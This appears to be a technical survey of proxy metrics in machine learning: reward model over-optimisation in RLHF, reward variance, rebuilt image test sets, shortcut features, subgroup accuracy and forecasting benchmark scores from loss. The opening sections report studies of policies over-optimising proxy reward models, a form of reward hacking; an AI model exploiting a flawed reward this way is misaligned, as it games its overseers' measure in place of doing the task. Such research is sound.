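Researchers call the decline in true quality over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of paying for human labels. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

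The gold score rose and then fell. It followed simple formulas in *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to *N* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *N* = 60,000.

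Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the held-out loss was hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. They found weak evidence for this, so held-out loss seems to help predict how well reward models withstand optimisation when they share a family and a source of labels.

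They had no clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their theory, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, no policy can improve its expected true reward by more than

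$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where *p* is the share of all answers that suit a given question. The part with *M* follows from a count. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and give no information about any others, and the expected maximum of *n* normal values grows only like √(2 ln *n*). Letting *K* grow far beyond ln(*pM*) therefore brings no gain and risks over-optimisation. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 37% if *p* is 1.

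Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each number of comparisons between 600 and 300,000, they found the *N* up to 8,192 with the best gold score. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √*M*. A line in ln *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Both experiments used a reward model for the final scoring, and people might judge the optimised answers differently.

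### The gaps between scores

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Policy gradient methods, the usual kind for language models, make an answer more probable if its score is above the policy's current average and less probable if it is below. The strength of this push is proportional to the difference. If a policy gives two answers equally often, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 push it 40 times as hard as scores of 0.51 and 0.49, although both pairs rank the same answer first.

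In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the gaps by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a question. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times as long. Multiplying every score by a constant would change the variance, so they put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. A reward model can have a low variance for a policy if its large gaps are between answers that the policy almost never gives. The same reward model can therefore work well for one policy and badly for another.

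Razin and colleagues also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can improve it quickly if it scores one good answer much higher than the rest.

They tested the theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B, again using a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by moving the large model's scores closer together without changing their order.

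| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of questions with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

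After one pass over the training questions, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. During the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself.

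The negative correlations may not be typical, because there were only six reward models and the researchers had built one of them to be accurate and slow. The advantage of high variance was also one of speed. In longer training with imperfect reward models, the gold score levelled off sooner and could fall, and accurate reward models generally reached a given gold score with less change to the policy.

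Shang and colleagues found that even rewards that rank answers in the wrong order can help training. In one of their simulations, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. When the mediocre answer was initially much more probable than the best one, training on the true rewards first moved nearly all the probability to the mediocre answer and then stalled. When the mediocre answer was falsely scored −1, training moved the probability directly to the best one. They saw a similar effect when they trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb, at once. If one constraint was much easier, giving half the reward for satisfying one could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, both schemes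 tended to work.

### Accuracy and best-of-N results

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the gaps between them make no difference. As Razin and colleagues point out, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best possible one for best-of-N. Accuracy should therefore be a better guide here than in reinforcement learning.

Malik and colleagues' benchmark has 1,865 questions, most with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores about 25%. They tested 113 reward models on it and also used each model to pick the best of 16 answers (best-of-16) to questions from seven other benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. The models' scores on the first benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with their average best-of-16 results. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that reward models with higher accuracy on its benchmark produced larger best-of-N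 gains in programming and mathematics.

Sixteen answers are too few to reveal many rare faults. Gui and colleagues looked for faults in the top scores with up to 32 answers per question, using data that Frick, Li and colleagues published with *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). They examined 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers were worse than average, and all six involved writing short Python programs. In the worst case, the program that the reward model InternLM2-7B scored highest out of 32 was correct 17 percentage points less often than one chosen at random.

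InternLM2-7B's ordinary accuracy was already a warning sign. Frick and colleagues had measured it at 44%, worse than guessing, on pairs of one correct and one incorrect program from the same task. Gui and colleagues found that accuracy predicted where a limit on *N* would help almost as well as their own measure of the top scores did. A reward model could have 99% accuracy even if the 0.5% of answers it scores highest are very bad, but their data contain no clear case of this. With only 32 answers per question, they could easily have missed one.

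### Accuracy and the trained policy

The evidence for further training is more mixed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy quality, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), the best language models came from reward models of moderate accuracy. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They tried a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes in ranking bad answers if those answers all score below the policy's average, because such answers rarely become more probable. This version usually predicted the language models' gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative.

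Frick and colleagues got a much better result with human judges. They used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each reward model. Each reward model scored 16 of Llama's answers to each of 8,000 questions. The highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" answer, and one from a random rank became the "rejected" answer. They trained each copy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. They then collected 12,190 votes from users who compared the resulting models without knowing which was which.

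Accuracy on pairs from earlier votes on the same website predicted the users' ranking best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave most weight to each reward model's weakest kinds of question. The ranking on RewardBench, an older benchmark with pairs from other sources, correlated negatively with the users' ranking. Accuracy probably worked well here partly because this form of DPO uses only the order of the scores, so reward variance can't slow it down. The pairs also came from the same kind of user who later judged the models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) similarly found that its benchmark, which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, predicted best-of-N and reinforcement learning results better than other benchmarks.

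More accurate reward models can also lead to better reinforcement learning. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between reward model accuracy and reinforcement learning performance in simulated robot tasks. But it measures accuracy by the average error in the scores, which depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order.

Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with reinforcement learning. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training, and a version that others had trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave poor results. Those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 all brought the policy to about the level of the DPO version, so higher accuracy within that range made little difference.

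Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. They were built from a different language model than the policy, and changing the penalty on KL divergence did not fix the problem. Results also dropped when the reward model had trained on different kinds of questions from those used in reinforcement learning. These same reward models still did well in best-of-N. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers doing reinforcement learning to apply the training recipe of a benchmark's top reward model to their own model, rather than download the top reward model itself.

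## Rebuilt test sets and shifted data

Like reward models, other classifiers often receive unfamiliar inputs because people use them in new places or the world changes. Held-out examples from the original source can't show how much this affects performance, so researchers collect new data, run many existing classifiers on the old and new data, and compare the results. Most of these studies compare accuracy on the two datasets but don't examine loss, so they test only the last of the three steps, from the measured task to the downstream one.

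### New test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The mildest change is a new test set made the same way as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. Researchers had been tuning classifiers on both datasets for almost ten years, often against the same test images, so the published accuracies might have been too high.

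For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues took new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind the original dataset, and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Two of them labelled the images, following the instructions that the dataset's makers had given to paid students. For ImageNet, they downloaded photographs that users had uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out the pictures that showed a given class, as the makers of ImageNet had done. The new test sets contained 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

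Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. These are some of the results.

| Dataset | Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
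| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A proxy can rank models well but give an inaccurate estimate of how good they are. The ranking hardly changed here, so an engineer could use either test set to choose the best of these classifiers. But to decide whether the best CIFAR-10 classifier is good enough, the engineer also needs its error rate, which was 1.6% on the original test set and 4.5%, nearly three times as high, on the rebuilt one.

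### Why accuracy fell

Recht and colleagues split the rise in the error rate into three parts. If *D* is the distribution behind the old test set and *D*′ the one behind the new,

$$E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{(E_D - E_{\text{old}})}_{\text{test-set reuse}} + \underbrace{(E_{D'} - E_D)}_{\text{different data}} + \underbrace{(E_{\text{new}} - E_{D'})}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

Sampling error is too small to explain the drop. With 10,000 images, it is at most about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence and two at 99.99%.

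Later models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than earlier ones did. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If overfitting to the reused test set had caused the drop, as many people expected, later models should have lost more, because they had been through more rounds of tuning on the same images. The bound for reused held-out data doesn't cover designs that depend on earlier scores, but years of such tuning left no visible sign of growing overfitting on these two datasets.

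Recht and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Researchers may act only on clear improvements, which limits how much they learn about the particular test images. Alternatively, standard training may produce such similar networks that researchers have few distinct ones to choose from. Their data don't support one reason over the other. They also acknowledge that reuse could have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, which this comparison couldn't detect.

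That leaves differences in the data. To see how much the choice of images matters, Recht and colleagues calculated a selection frequency for each candidate ImageNet image, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. They then built three test sets from the same pool of images.

| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
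| Images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs, but the choice among them changes accuracy by about 14 points. This is as large as the range in accuracy across the tested convolutional networks that outperformed AlexNet.

This is strong evidence that small decisions in data cleaning can produce a drop of the observed size. It doesn't fully explain the actual drop. The original images had an average frequency of 0.71, slightly below the matched set's, so they should have been no easier. But the frequencies are rough estimates, because some images had only about ten judges. The new CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for the models weren't much harder for people.

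### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues give a simple model of why the ranking survived. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill *s*, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

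The probit transform, which is the inverse of Φ, turns accuracy into a number that rises linearly with skill. Classifiers' transformed accuracies on any two test sets therefore lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's transformed accuracy drops by the same amount.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this well. All four classifiers in the table fell by 0.44 to 0.48 on the probit scale. The better ones lost fewer percentage points mainly because the same probit fall is a smaller change in accuracy near 100%, so their smaller drops aren't good evidence that they are more robust. But they didn't lose more on the probit scale either, so the case against growing overfitting still holds.

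In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern under larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to modern networks, and plotted accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on new data. In the table, R² is the share of variation that a straight line explains on the probit scale.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
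|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Computer-drawn objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
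| Wildlife cameras, networks without pretraining | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

In most of these cases, a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on new data almost perfectly, even though the new accuracy is usually lower. This pattern didn't hold for some other shifts. Among models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove this spread. The correlation was also much weaker for CIFAR-10 images with some kinds of artificial noise.

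Comparing existing models can't by itself show that raising accuracy on familiar data causes accuracy on shifted data to rise, because the models differ in many ways at once. Miller and colleagues therefore also changed one thing at a time. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, regularization, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line, which is good evidence that those changes help on both kinds of data. Pretraining put the wildlife models on a different line, so the gain on shifted data can depend on how a developer raises accuracy on familiar data.

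Such comparisons also miss faults that all the models share. If every network relied equally on the same misleading cue, all of them would do worse on the new data and their ranking could stay the same. To find the cause of the drop, researchers have to change the data or the training while keeping everything else fixed.

### A shortcut in numbers

One possible cause is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. The usual example is a classifier of cows and camels that relies on the background, because the cows in its training photographs stand on grass and the camels on sand. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that researchers object to such features as irrelevant to the task, unreliable on new data, unlike what a person would use, or socially harmful. Of these concerns, only reliability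 determines whether measured success carries over to new data.

In an invented example, a spam filter can use two features of each message, its wording and its arrival time. In the office that supplied the training mail, half the messages are spam. Wording indicates the correct label 85% of the time, and arrival time 95%, because most spam comes at night and most legitimate mail by day. The two features' errors are independent. A second office has customers on every continent, so arrival time is correct only 50% of the time, while wording is as reliable as before. The table gives the expected results for three filters whose probabilities are correct in the first office.

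| Features used | Loss, first office | Accuracy, first office | Loss, second office | Accuracy, second office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.42 | 85% | 0.42 | 85% |
| Arrival time | 0.20 | 95% | 1.52 | 50% |
| Both | 0.14 | 95% | 1.00 | 50% |

The filter with both features has the lowest loss in the first office. When the two features disagree, it gives a probability of 77% to the label that arrival time suggests, so it makes the same decisions as the filter that uses arrival time alone, and wording changes only its confidence. In the second office it does no better than chance, while the filter with three times its loss in the first office is still right on 85% of messages.

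This isn't overfitting, because the losses in the table are expected losses. Testing on held-out mail from the first office would confirm them, and training on more mail from that office wouldn't help.

*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes a similar effect in real images of buses and trucks. The researchers strengthened the link between colour and class in the training images from 0.75 to 0.9. The score for trucks rose by 4.2% on test images with the same link but fell by 21% on the original test images, which had no added link.

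If wording always gave the right label, a filter could reach zero loss without using arrival time. A real network may still use a shortcut because it is easier to learn. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues tested this with pairs of handwritten digits in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025). A dim digit always gave the label, and a brighter one matched the label in 97.5% of the training images. Networks trained with higher learning rates relied more on the dim digit and were more accurate when the bright one no longer predicted the label. Training settings can therefore affect how much a network uses a shortcut, even with the same data.

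### When the line reverses

If some classifiers use a shortcut more than others, the ones that do best on familiar data may do worst on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues produced this reversal in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) by combining a shortcut with wrong training labels.

Their first experiment used coloured handwritten digits. The label recorded whether the digit was below five, and the colour partly indicated the label. The researchers mislabelled some of the training digits, then trained small networks of different widths until the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. They tested the networks on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label. Networks that were more accurate on the training distribution were also more accurate on the new digits when few training labels were wrong, but less accurate on them when many were wrong.

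The second experiment used satellite images of five kinds of site. In 90% of the training images, the region of the world and the type of site followed a fixed pairing. Sanyal and colleagues applied label noise to each training label with probability 0.5 and trained about 400 networks. The test images came from later years. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on the test images. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller networks prevented a complete fit to the noisy labels. With noisy labels but no link between region and site type, the two accuracies were almost unrelated.

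So in these images, the relation reversed only when the shortcut, the noise and the complete fit were all present. This is better evidence about causes than a comparison of existing models, because the researchers changed each factor deliberately. But the noise was extreme, and milder noise may not reverse the relation.

Sanyal and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about linear classifiers. A few features determine the true label, and the rest, called nuisance features, are irrelevant to it. As in benign overfitting, a classifier uses the nuisance features to fit wrong labels, which may do little harm on data like the training data. The theorem concerns new data in which the nuisance features have changed.

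Suppose the classifier uses *k* nuisance features, with weights between τ and *M* in size (τ no longer means difficulty). The second condition is that the shift pushes against these weights, by at least γ per unit of weight on average. It then lowers the classifier's score by at least *k*τγ on average. The third condition is that the scores of the examples labelled positive are at most *C*, which is below *k*τγ. If σ measures the random variation of the shift in each feature, the probability that a positive score drops to zero or below is at least

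$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{(k\tau\gamma-C)^2}{2k\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

For example, suppose every nuisance weight has magnitude 0.1, with γ = 0.25, σ = 1 and *C* = 2. With 200 nuisance features, the shift lowers the score by at least 5 on average, and the decision changes at least 89% of the time. With 50, the shift lowers the score by at least 1.25 on average, and the theorem doesn't guarantee how often the decision changes.

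More data can make this worse. If the share of wrong labels stays the same, a larger training set contains more of them, and the classifier has to use more nuisance features to fit them. In a simulation with one informative feature and 299 nuisance features, enlarging the noisy training set improved accuracy on familiar data but reduced it on shifted data.

The second condition is the hardest to accept. In the simulation, Sanyal and colleagues designed the shift after training so that it opposed the classifier's weights. When they rotated the shift towards a right angle to the weights, the relation became positive again. There is no reason to expect a natural shift to oppose a classifier so exactly, although they argue that partial opposition is enough. They didn't design the satellite test images this way, so the reversal on those images doesn't depend on a constructed shift.

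More data can also reduce the harm from a shortcut. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested ordinary training on another version of the coloured digits. Accuracy on shifted data rose from 69% with 500 examples to 90% with 2,000. A classifier given the digits without colour rose from 82% to 93%, so the accuracy lost to the shortcut fell from 13 points to 3.

### Subgroups behind the average

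A shortcut can do harm even when the data don't change. In the first office, the spam filter with both features is 95% accurate because it correctly classifies every message that arrives at the usual time for its kind and misclassifies all of the other 5%.

Real classifiers rarely fail so completely, but the gaps can be large. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured these accuracies after ordinary training.

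| Dataset | Task | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour, which is linked to gender | 95.0% | 57.6% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments, with demographic groups | 85.4% | 63.2% |
| MultiNLI | Contradictions between sentences, linked to words like "never" | 81.0% | 66.4% |
| Waterbirds | Land and water birds, linked to the background | 84.1% | 69.1% |
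| CheXpert | Chest X-rays, with demographic groups | 88.6% | 41.7% |

A classifier's average accuracy doesn't determine its accuracy on the worst group. On CelebA, a correction that Gourabathina and colleagues designed raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 82.8%, while the average rose only from 95.0% to 95.2%. On CheXpert, retraining the last layer with balanced classes raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.6% but lowered the average to 79.3%. Choosing between the two CheXpert classifiers by average accuracy would therefore have favored the original, which misclassified most patients in its worst group.

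Results also vary between experiments. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) reports an average of 81.1% on Waterbirds after ordinary training, close to the 84.1% above, but only 34.4% in one group. Differences in training setup may explain the variation.

The training loss may not reveal the weak group either. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, points out that once training has converged, loss no longer separates the examples that follow the shortcut from the exceptions. The network fits the exceptions too, but a fixed change to the inputs flips its predictions for them far more often. Kumar used this to find the exceptions and gave them more weight in a new training run. Accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

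Engineers who know the groups in advance can measure each one separately, but often they don't know them. Gourabathina and colleagues showed that training a model to do better on the worst-performing known group can make it perform worse on an unlisted group than ordinary training would.

### Do shift benchmarks test shortcuts?

If shortcuts were a serious problem, methods designed to avoid them should beat ordinary training on shifted data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on seven datasets and found that ordinary loss minimisation, done carefully, matched the best of them. Together with accuracy on the line, this suggested that shortcuts rarely matter in practice.

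Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of these benchmarks can't support that conclusion because their shifts don't make shortcuts harmful. In the example of the two offices, if arrival time were right 90% of the time in the second office instead of 50%, the filter that relies on it would still beat the wording filter there, 90% to 85%. The ranking reverses only if arrival time is right less than 85% of the time. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* similarly states that a shortcut becomes harmful only if its link with the label reverses or weakens enough, and that accuracy on the line then disappears.

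If a benchmark shows a clear line, its models may therefore be using no shortcut, or they may be using one that still works on the new data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for events, such as a pandemic, that naturally change the links that shortcuts rely on.

A benchmark can also contain both kinds of example. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded which new examples each of hundreds or thousands of models got right. They used one set of models to search for large subsets of these examples on which models with higher familiar accuracy did worse, and another set to check the result. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower between familiar accuracy and accuracy on the subset.

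| New data | Examples | Largest subset with a negative relation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Objects in everyday photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 on the subset. The overall correlation can be positive because accuracy on the other 23% of images rises steeply enough to outweigh the fall on the subset.

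The search was designed to find negative correlations, so its success needs careful checking. Random subsets kept the positive relation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the subsets it found aren't simply hard or mislabelled images. The result also held, though more weakly, when the search and the check used models with different architectures. It is much less clear what the subsets have in common, since a negative correlation doesn't identify the feature responsible. Among the X-rays, one group of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, a difference too small to explain the reversal.

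Some researchers object that a feature isn't a shortcut if it helps on the new data as a whole. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that a real-world benchmark can preserve a harmful link in both its training and test data, so the average looks good while some people get worse results. The disagreement is partly about whose results should count, which a correlation can't settle.

Newer models also make mistakes of this kind. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language models on questions about pictures with misleading cues. The best model answered 37.9% correctly.

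Engineers often have no labels for new data, so they use methods that predict accuracy from a model's outputs alone. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that these methods failed when subgroups had strong shortcuts but worked much better when they did not, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 on one dataset. An engineer who suspects a shortcut therefore needs some labelled examples from the setting where the classifier will be used, including cases where the shortcut suggests the wrong label.

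## Predicting benchmark scores from language-model loss

Developers of language models often need to predict how accurate a model will be before they train it. Training a model with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, can take 17,000 GPU hours, so developers train much smaller models and extrapolate. They can forecast a large model's loss quite well this way, but they compare finished models by their benchmark scores. Several groups have therefore fitted curves that predict benchmark scores from loss.

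### From computation to loss to score

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 0.011 to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They predicted scores in two stages. The first stage predicts the loss on held-out text from the amount of computation:

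$$L = L_{\min} + \big(aM^{\eta} + bM^{-\eta}\big)\,C^{-\eta}.$$

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is about six per parameter per token. *M* is the number of training tokens per parameter, and *L*_min is the lowest achievable loss. The second stage turns the loss into an average error rate over 17 benchmarks:

$$\text{error} = \varepsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}.$$

All the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to small models. For models trained on RedPajama, the two formulas are

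$$L = 1.84 + \big(212\,M^{0.136} + 367\,M^{-0.136}\big)\,C^{-0.136},$$
$$\text{error} = 0.857 - 2.21\,e^{-0.715L}.$$

The largest model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens, so *M* is 20 and *C* is about 5.7 × 10²¹. The expression in brackets is about 563, and multiplying it by *C*^−0.136, or 0.0011, gives 0.62. The predicted loss is 2.46 nats, and the predicted error is 0.857 − 0.381, or 47.6%. This differed from the measured error by 0.05% of the measured value, although the models used for the fit took 20 times less computation in total. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, the formulas predict an error of about 50%, which was off by 3.6% of the measured value, or nearly two percentage points.

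According to the second formula, the same reduction in loss lowers the error more when the loss is already lower. Going from 3.5 to 3.4 nats lowers the error by 1.3 points, while going from 2.46 to 2.36 nats lowers it by 2.8 points.

The near-perfect prediction for the largest model was partly luck. The relative errors for models of the same size trained on C4 and RefinedWeb were 0.14% and 2.9%. The fit also depended heavily on one model with 1.4 billion parameters, which took a fair amount of compute to train. Without it, the relative error on RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.6%, or about five points. Predicting loss took less compute. Fitting the first formula took about 100 GPU hours, compared with 1,000 for the second.

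### Averages and single benchmarks

Gadre and colleagues were much less successful at predicting scores on individual benchmarks. The table gives the relative error of these predictions for the models with 6.9 billion parameters.

| Training text | School science (ARC-Easy) | Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | Science facts (OpenBookQA) | Plausible endings (HellaSwag) | Average of 17 benchmarks |
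|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.9% |

Average accuracy across many benchmarks can be predictable even when accuracy on each one isn't. Suppose accuracy on each of 17 benchmarks jumps from 25% to 75%, and the jumps come at losses of 3.40, 3.35, 3.30 and so on down to 2.60. Nobody could forecast a particular jump from models that haven't reached it, but the average rises by about three points at every step, which is close to a straight line. Averaging also cancels out errors in opposite directions. A developer can use such a forecast to judge whether a larger model will be better overall, but not whether it will be better at a particular job.

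In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined the same data one benchmark at a time. Gadre and colleagues had evaluated their models on 46 benchmarks before selecting the 17. Lourie and colleagues sorted all 46 into six types of curve.

| Type | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss |
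| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example by rising and then falling |
| Noisy | It improves, but with large random variation |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | It follows an S-shaped curve, with a steep rise that is hard to extrapolate |

Only 18 of the 46 benchmarks, or 39%, were predictable.

That share probably understates how often loss is useful for larger models. Most of the 104 models had fewer than half a billion parameters, and some of the benchmarks were too hard for them. Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 benchmarks because at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten guessing by ten points on each. The two papers also disagree less than their titles suggest, since Gadre and colleagues themselves reported that predictions for single benchmarks were poor. But the 46 benchmarks are widely used, so a developer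 can't assume that loss will predict scores on a new one.

The type of curve can also change with the details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared these models with 200 checkpoints of 20 million to 1 billion parameters from another project. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in the first group, whose version of the test had fewer answer choices, and followed a clean curve in the second. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the second group showed no trend because its losses covered too narrow a range. Some irregularities may be due to software faults. The evaluation program that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their experiments had wrong answers in its key for the Social IQa benchmark.

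### The choice of validation text

To compare models trained on different datasets, a developer has to measure their losses on the same text, and the choice of text can change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues plotted scores against loss for models trained on C4 and RedPajama, measuring loss once on C4 text and once on code in 100 programming languages.

On HellaSwag, the models trained on C4 and those trained on RedPajama followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When loss was measured on code, the C4 models seemed much better than the RedPajama models at the same loss. On CoQA, which asks questions in the form of a conversation, the RedPajama models seemed better when loss was measured on C4 text, and the C4 models seemed better when it was measured on code.

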